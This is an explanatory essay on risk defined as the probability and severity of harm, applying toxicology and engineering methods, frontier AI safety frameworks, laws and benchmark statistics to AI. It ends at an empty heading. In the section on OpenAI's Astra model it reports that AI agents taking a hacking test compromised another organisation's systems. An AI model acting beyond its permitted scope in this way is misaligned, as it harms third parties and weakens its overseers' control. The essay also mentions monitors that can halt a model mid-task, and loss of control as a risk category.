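# Risk as the probability of harm: conventional risk science applied to AI

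## What does it mean to define risk as the probability of harm?

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, usually to decide what to do about it. Toxicologists developed much of it to estimate the chance that a chemical causes disease, and nuclear engineers developed another large part to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Regulators, standards bodies and AI developers have more recently begun to apply these methods to artificial intelligence. The first step is to define the terms, because "risk", "hazard" and "danger" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, and an assessor who doesn't distinguish them cannot calculate the risk.

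### Hazard, exposure and harm

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists misleading medical advice as a failure of current AI systems, alongside fabricated information and flawed code, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child, receives an adult dose, and gives it. The harm is the injury to the child's liver. The hazard is the chatbot's capacity to produce wrong doses, which exists even if nobody asks about one. Exposure starts when people ask the chatbot about doses and read the replies, and an assessor can measure it by how many people ask, how often and over how long. Severity is how bad the injury is, from a night of vomiting to death. Probability is how likely the injury is to happen.

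The most widely copied definitions of these terms come from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a manual by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether something then goes wrong, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage.

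A made-up example shows how the parts multiply. Suppose a million people ask the chatbot ten million dosing questions in a year. One reply in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, which makes 1,000 bad replies. One reader in ten acts on the reply without checking the packet, so 100 people take or give a wrong dose. One wrong dose in twenty causes an injury, which makes five injuries a year. The developer can halve that figure by halving the error rate. It can also do so without changing the hazard, by persuading half of the careless readers to check the packet or by steering half the questions to a pharmacist.

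Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use an ocean to illustrate the same distinction between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a large liner, so they write risk as hazard divided by safeguards. Awareness counts as a safeguard, so a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero.

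The distinction matters a good deal for AI because developers mostly measure the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates largely stop at what a model can do. A high score on a test of dangerous chemistry is one input to a risk estimate, which also needs to cover who would use the model, against what target, and how far they would get.

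Someone also has to decide what counts as harm before any can be counted. ISO/IEC Guide 51 limits harm to injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. A hiring system that wrongly ranks one group of applicants lower causes neither in any obvious way, so an assessor who followed the guide strictly would record no harm. The EU AI Act is broader and includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights in its definition of a "serious incident". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is broader still and includes negative social developments. A wider definition covers more of AI's effects but makes it harder to say when one unit of harm has occurred.

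### Two usages of one word

Specialists disagree about whether severity belongs in the definition of risk. Toxicologists and epidemiologists often leave it out. The dictionary of IUPAC, the international chemists' union, defines risk as the probability of adverse effects from an agent under specified circumstances. Engineers and EU lawmakers usually include severity. Article 3 of the AI Act, for example, combines probability and severity in almost the same words as Guide 51. But Paté-Cornell, an engineer, writes for the Hoover Institution that risk can simply be the probability that a system fails within a given time. *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, gives both definitions in a single glossary entry.

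The disagreement over whether risk includes severity is smaller than it looks. An epidemiologist estimating the risk of lung cancer has already specified the harm, which fixes most of its severity, so only the probability is left to estimate. An engineer at a chemical plant has to compare harms as different as a sprained wrist and an explosion, and so has to consider severity too. Both can define risk as the probability of a stated harm in a stated population and period, together with the severity of that harm. If the harm isn't stated, "this model carries less risk than that one" could mean that it fails less often or that its failures do less damage.

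The European Parliament wanted a more detailed definition for AI. Its draft of the Act, as Digital Policy Alert reproduces it, also defined a "significant risk" by its intensity, how long its effects last, and whether it can affect one person, many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 does not include that definition.

Managers also use a much broader definition of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, bad or both, according to the notes reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted this definition, because they hold that risk requires a possible loss. In their example, an heir who doesn't yet know whether an inheritance will be one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk. Under the ISO 31000 definition,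 the heir may well face a risk.

For the company behind the medicines chatbot, risk in the ISO 31000 sense includes a late launch, a lawsuit and unexpectedly good sales. An injury to a child counts only to the extent that it affects the company's objectives. This is a reasonable way to run a company but a poor way to measure what happens to people outside it. Touzet and colleagues set ISO 31000 aside for roughly this reason. They say it deals mainly with risk to an organisation, while the risk from advanced AI extends to society at large.

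### The triplet, and why one number is not enough

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick define hazard as the list of scenarios and damages left when the probabilities are removed from a risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses the three questions, as its *Probabilistic risk analysis* shows.

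Many practitioners compress the list into one figure. Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose an assessor finds three ways a faulty update to the chatbot could injure people in a given year, at most one of which will happen. The first has a probability of 0.2 and injures one person, the second has a probability of 0.02 and injures ten, and the third has a probability of 0.001 and injures a thousand. The expected harm is 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.0, or 1.4 injuries a year. More than two thirds of it comes from the third scenario, which will probably never happen.

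Expected harm is convenient for adding up costs, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. Suppose two chatbots have ten million users each. Chatbot A makes scattered errors that kill about ten people a year, one at a time. Chatbot B makes no scattered errors, but each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an update gives every user the same wrong dose and kills 10,000 people. Both have an expected harm of about ten deaths a year.

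| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Expected deaths over 50 years | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of no deaths in 50 years | practically nil | about 95% |
| Chance of at least one event killing 10,000 in 50 years | practically nil | about 5% |

The two chatbots have the same expected harm but differ in almost every other way. After a year of chatbot A, its developer has a record of deaths to study and perhaps learn from. Even after fifty years, chatbot B's record most likely looks the same as a harmless product's. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than the common probability *times* consequence, because multiplication would equate a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

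Their alternative is a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of damage at least that large. To draw it, the assessor ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. In the three-scenario example, the chance of at least one injury is 0.221, of at least ten 0.021, and of at least a thousand 0.001. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made such curves famous by plotting the frequency of accidents, including air crashes and dam failures, against the number of people killed. Curves are harder to rank than single numbers because two curves may cross. An analyst can reduce a curve to a single number by giving large disasters extra weight, but the analyst chooses the weight, and the reader can't see it in the result.

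No finite list of scenarios can cover everything that might happen, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the assessor should add a category called "other" and give it a probability like the rest. There is always some evidence for that probability, namely that nothing in the category has happened so far. They add that the alternatives to building a reactor also need a risk analysis, which will be just as incomplete. The reply is logically sound, but it is less reassuring when the record is short, as it is for an AI model that its developer replaces within a year.

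### Per what, and for whom

A risk figure is meaningless without a unit. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, combines a probability per year with a consequence in euros to give a risk in euros per year. Even with units, the same injuries can produce very different figures. For the medicines chatbot, which causes five injuries a year, the risk of injury is one in two million per question. Per user, it averages one in 200,000 a year, or about one in 4,000 over fifty years of use. The chance that at least one user is harmed this year is above 99%. A company spokesman could truthfully quote the first of these figures, and a campaigner the last.

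Risk also differs between users, which an average doesn't show. The typical user in this example asks the chatbot ten dosing questions a year. A carer who asks ten a week runs a risk of roughly one in 3,800 a year, more than fifty times the average, even though the chatbot's error rate is the same for both.

Individual risk is the probability that a given person comes to harm. Societal risk is the probability that a single event harms many people. Chatbots A and B impose the same individual risk on their users, one death per million people per year on average, so a user who cared only about staying alive would have no reason to prefer either. A health minister would have a reason, because ten thousand deaths in a week would overwhelm hospitals that could cope with the same number spread over a thousand years.

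Software is prone to the second pattern because every copy of a model has the same flaw, whereas human pharmacists mostly make different mistakes on different days. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers something close to this pattern when it refers to effects "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Individual risk is usually calculated by dividing total harm by the number of users, which removes the information that would reveal the pattern.

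### Frequency and belief

The word "probability" has had two meanings for at least two centuries. One is a long-run frequency. For example, out of a very large number of dosing replies, one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, which someone could verify by checking enough replies. The other is a degree of belief, or how confident someone is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick think both meanings are valid but describe different things, so they call the first "frequency" and the second "probability".

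They give degrees of belief a definite meaning by comparing them to a lottery. A person about to draw blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 has some level of confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. That level of confidence is a probability of 0.632. Someone who gives the same probability to an event that can happen only once, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow, is as confident of that event as of drawing 632 or lower.

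People can hold different beliefs about the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man didn't know about the snake, so he would have said that reaching for his mail carried no risk.

For much of AI risk, probability has to mean degree of belief, because there are no counts of how often the harms occur. According to Computer Weekly's account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks. A tester can sample a model's answers for wrong doses, but nobody can sample years to count how often a model helps to start an epidemic.

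An assessor can also be unsure of a frequency and assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose engineers have long experience of systems like chatbot B and know that disasters strike one in a thousand of them each year. Now suppose instead that the design is new, and the assessor thinks it equally likely that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause a disaster once in 500 years on average, or no flaw and no disasters. The probability of a disaster in a given year is again one in a thousand, half of one in 500. But a good inspection could show whether the new design has the flaw, while it would not improve the odds for the familiar one. Kaplan and Garrick therefore want assessors to report a spread of possible frequencies, for example that they are 90% confident that damage of a given size occurs no more often than some stated rate.

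### What "safe" means

Engineers call something "safe" when its risk is tolerable, because they consider nothing free of risk. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, and explains a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. It also recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", in case buyers take the word "safety" as a guarantee.

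Measurement alone therefore cannot show that a system is safe. A laboratory can establish that the chatbot injures one user in 200,000 a year. Whether that is safe depends on how much risk people will accept, which may differ between a hospital ward, where a nurse checks the dose, and a home, where the user may be alone. Gipiškis and colleagues say that deciding whether the risk from general-purpose AI is acceptable takes both moral and technical judgement, and that a developer's engineers and managers should not make the moral judgement on their own. In older industries, engineers can often look up the accepted level of risk in a standard. AI has few such levels, and how to set them is a long debate in itself.

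The risk communication expert Peter Sandman drew a more radical conclusion, which the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* applies to AI. He defined risk as hazard *plus outrage*, where hazard is what experts mean by risk, the probability and magnitude of harm, and outrage is what the public means by it. The definition is awkward because anger does not make an injury more likely, but it is useful as a warning. Public anger is evidence about what people will tolerate, and if safety depends on what they tolerate, an assessment that ignores the anger is incomplete.

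### The Red Book

Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. But in the 1970s, according to the forever-chemicals essay, four American federal agencies drew wildly different estimates from the same studies, because each had its own way of extrapolating from high doses in rats to low doses in people. Earlier regulation had dealt mainly with acute poisoning, for which officials could find a dose with no visible effect and apply a safety margin. Then chemists learned to detect smaller traces of more substances, just as public attention turned to cancer. Fewer than 30 agents were definitely linked to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animals. Disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde followed, and some critics feared that officials were bending the science to fit the policy they wanted.

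The National Research Council produced *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, after Congress asked for a study. It divides risk assessment into four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether an agent can cause a given harm. Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to how often the harm occurs, though what this step means for AI is far from obvious. Exposure assessment determines who is exposed to the agent, how much and for how long, with particular attention to vulnerable groups such as young children and pregnant women. Risk characterisation combines the exposure and dose-response results to estimate how much harm to expect and how uncertain that estimate is.

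For the medicines chatbot, hazard identification means finding out whether it ever recommends dangerous doses. A developer who only tests the model has completed just this first step of the four. Exposure assessment means finding out who asks it about doses, and a developer with usage logs has better data on that than most toxicologists can get.

All four steps belong to risk assessment. Deciding what to do about the result is risk management. The book's first chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, assigns to risk management the value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and how much it is reasonable to spend on control. The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management conceptually separate so that outsiders could tell which parts of a decision rested on evidence and which on political or economic preference.

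The committee did not believe that assessment could be free of policy. Where data ran out, assessors had to choose among several scientifically plausible assumptions, and some of those choices depended on how cautious they wanted to be. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and blamed part of the controversy on officials who confused them with the broader choices of risk management. It also did not want a separate agency for assessment, arguing that moving the scientists would not give them better data and would make them slower to answer the regulators who needed them. The forever-chemicals essay credits the book with "a hard line" between assessment and management, which describes the definitions fairly but makes the recommendations sound stricter than they were.

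The consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticized risk assessment as a "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" that could become a standing excuse for delay. The essay partly agrees and extends his concern to AI: when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much that conclusion depended on the choice of test. The Red Book's committee proposed a modest remedy for the equivalent problem in chemicals. Agencies would explain in every assessment why they had chosen one assumption over another, and independent scientists would review the major assessments early enough to affect decisions.

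## How have AI developers and lawmakers turned safety into risk management?

The Red Book's committee advised government agencies, which assessed chemicals made by others. In AI, the company that builds a model usually assesses the risk itself, decides whether to accept it, and writes the policy that governs both steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023, and eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California, New York and the EU have since imposed legal duties that build on these policies.

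The policies cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and mostly deal with the worst harms these models might cause, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. The medicines chatbot, with its five injuries a year, would fall outside nearly all of these policies.

### The cycle, step by step

In risk management, an organisation sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each harm is, evaluates the results against the criteria, reduces any risk that is too high, monitors what happens, and repeats the cycle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with older industries along roughly this sequence and finds a difference at the first step. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for catastrophic failures, while AI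 developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds for weapons, and another that its models would cross if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

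Google narrows a wide range of risks to four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short but push aside harms that build up slowly or that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A year later, OpenAI included persuasion as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

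Analysis consists mostly of testing the model. OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to make it do more. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These precautions are sensible, but they address only the hazard.

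Evaluation means comparing the results with the criteria. If a model reaches none of its thresholds, Google accepts the risk, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models can already do, and how often related events have happened. Google acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. When the same company assesses and accepts the risk, outsiders find it harder to tell evidence from preference, which was the Red Book committee's concern.

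For a model at a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the practice. An aircraft engine's safety case draws on design decisions made throughout the engine's development, as well as test flights. Safety cases for AI mostly concern whether to release a finished model, and they rely on the developer having found nothing wrong with it.

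### A model at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was developing, illustrates the last two steps, reduction and monitoring. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

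OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitors that can stop it mid-task, and gave only a group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. After an earlier incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another organisation's systems, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into a new one with decoy targets. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra targeted them in none.

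OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its evidence includes a refusal rate of 91.5% on attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyber misuse, up from 59% for the older model. The refusal rate has improved, but it isn't a probability of harm. To estimate the chance of a billion-dollar attack from it, an assessor would also need to know how many attackers will try, how often they will get past the other safeguards, and how often a harmful answer leads to a successful attack. The announcement has no figures for these.

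Most policies also cover the case where safeguards are inadequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development plans in eight of twelve company policies. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the hacking incident, it paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. An outsider can't easily tell whether this was the halt the framework called for.

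### What the law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that offer models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not these duties.

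*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. A template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and acceptance. Under the chapter, analysis includes tracing the steps from the model to the harm (risk modelling) and estimating the harm's probability and severity (risk estimation). The estimate can be in words, so "unlikely" may be enough. For acceptance, companies must set measurable tiers for the main risks, defined by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates.

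The Code therefore requires companies to estimate probability but lets them base their decisions on capability. OpenAI's governance framework is an example. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its published tiers describe abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. It covers only three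 kinds of incident: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The risk from Chatbot B, whose faulty update could kill 10,000 people with the same wrong dose, would probably fall outside the definition.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

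Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to make weaker, vaguer commitments that are hard to break.

### Measuring ability instead of risk

Capability thresholds have the advantage that a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it. The probability of harm is harder to estimate, since it also depends on attackers, defences and users that the developer doesn't control, and the worst harms have no past cases to count. A threshold works particularly well while models remain below it, because a model that can't explain how to make a weapon won't help anyone make one, however many people ask.

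Once a model crosses the threshold, that argument no longer applies. The developer then needs to know how large the risk is and how much the safeguards reduce it, which the threshold cannot show. Suppose two models are in the same tier because they have the same ability to help make a biological weapon. Suppose also that one user in 100 million would try, safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, and one in ten of the remaining attempts succeeds. If the first model has 500 million users, the chance of a successful attack is about one in 200. If the second is open only to 200 scientists, who are no more or less dangerous than other users, the chance is one in 500 million.

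Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Developers then find it harder to justify a particular safeguard, because they haven't tied it to a specific accident or attack. Thresholds also work poorly for some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, which may not show up as an ability of the model.

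Stating a probability would also let outsiders compare it with a limit. Several researchers have proposed numerical limits for AI, but none of the three companies has built its framework around one.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI measured how far company policies are from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance, and published the results in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They recorded quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that readers can check their judgement.

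Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, which the scorers wanted expressed as a probability and a severity. Companies tended to write that a risk must be "acceptable" or not "severe" without giving a condition anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it changes.

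The low totals need careful interpretation. The scorers took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI's Siméon Campos had helped to write, so a company that disagreed with the framework would naturally score badly. They also scored written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a sparse policy. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies. But the comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

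### What safety benchmarks measure

Companies could estimate probabilities better if their tests produced the right data. Many tests are benchmarks, standard sets of prompts with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

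A failure rate looks like a probability, but it is the share of failures on prompts that the benchmark's designers chose. Real users ask different things. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction, which is to multiply the failure rate by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a large collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of harmful prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But requests about sexual content were also far more common, at 5.93% of queries against 0.05%. By the formula, a harmful reply about self-harm occurs about once in 91,000 queries and one about sexual content about once in 110, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints about 0.0012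 for sexual content, but its formula gives 0.0090. Its figure for violence is also wrong.)

The correction accounts for exposure, which most benchmarks leave out. It still assumes that the model responds to real requests as it does to test prompts. It also counts replies rather than injuries, although one reply that encourages a suicide may matter more than 800 obscene ones. For the medicines chatbot, a benchmark would measure the error rate but not how many people act on the errors.

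### Marginal risk

Developers often avoid the question of total risk by asking how much risk their own model adds. This marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose that people would still have asked the medicines chatbot's ten million questions if it didn't exist, and that the other sources of advice would have caused these (invented) numbers of injuries:

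| Baseline | Injuries a year under the baseline | Marginal risk of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist | 1 | +4 |
| The developer's previous model | 6 | −1 |
| A web search | 8 | −3 |
| A competitor's chatbot | 5 | 0 |

The chatbot causes five injuries in every row, and the developer can choose which row to publish.

There is still a good case for using marginal risk, because a product should be judged by the risk it adds. If people would otherwise use a worse source, keeping the chatbot off the market would cause three more injuries a year, and a regulator who counted only the chatbot's five injuries would miss this. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. But people have already accepted the risk of the existing railway, whereas the baseline for an AI model may be a competitor's model whose risk nobody has agreed to.

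The rule causes trouble when everyone uses it. Suppose a developer allows each new model to add at most 10% to the risk of the one before, and releases six a year. Every release passes, and after two years the risk has more than tripled. If 10% seems too much, the developer can release twice as often in steps of 5%, and the risk will rise by about as much. Ziosi and colleagues warn that moving baselines could let the total risk grow undetected.

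Marginal risks may also add up to less than the total. Suppose ten companies have models that would all help the same terrorist equally well, and together these models create a 1% chance of an attack each year. The terrorist needs only one model, so withdrawing any one of them barely changes the risk. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the ten together are responsible for the whole 1%.

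The three companies all leave room for arguments about how much risk a release adds to what already exists. Google notes that releasing its model probably adds little risk if other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than that competitor. The last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to the competitor's level, but the least careful company can still influence everyone else's standard.

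Anthropic once committed to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It now promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the Risk Report. Acknowledging the absolute risk is more honest than reporting the marginal figure alone, but it doesn't reduce the total risk. No single company can reduce it, which is why Anthropic recommends that outside bodies govern all the frontier developers together.

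Another partial remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and one of Anthropic's weapons thresholds suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This stops the baseline from rising with each release, but the comparison gradually stops describing any choice people actually have.

### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

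Laws and company policies treat AI safety largely as risk management. Some researchers go further and define AI safety as safety engineering applied to AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) disagree in *What Is AI Safety?* and define the field by its aim. On their definition, it includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the method. They argue that for the engineering view to differ from theirs, it must hold that work counts as AI safety only to the extent that it uses engineering methods.

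Limiting AI safety to engineering methods would exclude much of the work meant to reduce harm. Philosophers have argued that very different goals could all lead an AI system to seek resources and power. Others study whose values AI should follow, and governance researchers have proposed licences for models that use large amounts of computing power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about how the field is defined because the definition affects who gets funding and whom policymakers consult. For the same reason, they object to reserving "AI safety" for future catastrophes, which sidelines researchers who work on bias and privacy.

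Defenders of the engineering view could reply that it is broader than this, because hazard identification is one of its standard activities. A philosopher who argues that a future system might seek power is identifying a hazard, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini class some research on badly specified goals as hazard identification. The reply is weaker for the licensing proposals, because a licence can reduce risk without anyone analysing a particular system. The people who drafted SB 53 would not count as working on AI safety under a strict engineering definition.

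## How much evidence does it take to show that a harm is rare?

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count how often the event occurs. If testers check 10,000 of the medicines chatbot's replies and find 100 dangerous doses, they estimate the error rate at 1%. The precision depends on how many errors they find. With k errors, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96/√k times the estimate on either side, which is about 20% of the estimate for 100 errors and about 10% for 400.

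A chatbot that makes an average of one dangerous error in 20,000 replies will, more often than not, make none in a test of 10,000. Counting errors would then give an estimated rate of zero, which is too low. Testers can instead work out how high the rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Assume that every use of a system has the same probability p of causing harm, and that the uses are independent, so that harm in one makes harm in another no more likely. The chance that one use causes no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, set that chance to 5% and solve:

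(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true probability were above 3/n, we would see no harm in n trials less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound and the shortcut the rule of three.

Drug researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000.

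For the medicines chatbot, which answers ten million dosing questions a year, the rule gives these figures:

| Claim about harm per use | Harmless uses needed | Time in service | Time for one expert to check the replies, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one in a thousand | 3,000 | Under 3 hours | 50 hours |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 16 weeks | 25 working years |
| Below one in 100 million | 300 million | 30 years | 2,500 working years |

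A developer can therefore support the first claim before release and the second only with a large team or a reliable automatic checker. The developer cannot support the third with this chatbot, though a product with hundreds of millions of users could reach 300 million uses within days.

These are minimum figures. The chatbot injures someone about once in two million questions, so it is twice as safe as the one-in-a-million claim requires. Over three million questions, it would still cause 1.5 injuries on average, and a regulator who required zero injuries would reject it about 78% of the time.

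A record of no harm is also weak evidence if nobody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting a count of zero. If only one injury in ten reaches the developer, the upper bound on the injury rate after n uses with no reported injury is 30/n. Chatbot developers can count many uses but rarely learn what the user did next. Complaints don't solve this problem, because nobody knows what share of injured users complain. Drug regulators have the same difficulty, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is.

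The assessor also has to count the right kind of trial. Chatbot B has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster in which a faulty update reaches every user and kills 10,000 people. Billions of harmless replies this year are almost no evidence about next year's updates. Each trial is a year, so it would take 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the annual chance is below one in a thousand.

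### Driverless cars: the forecast and the record

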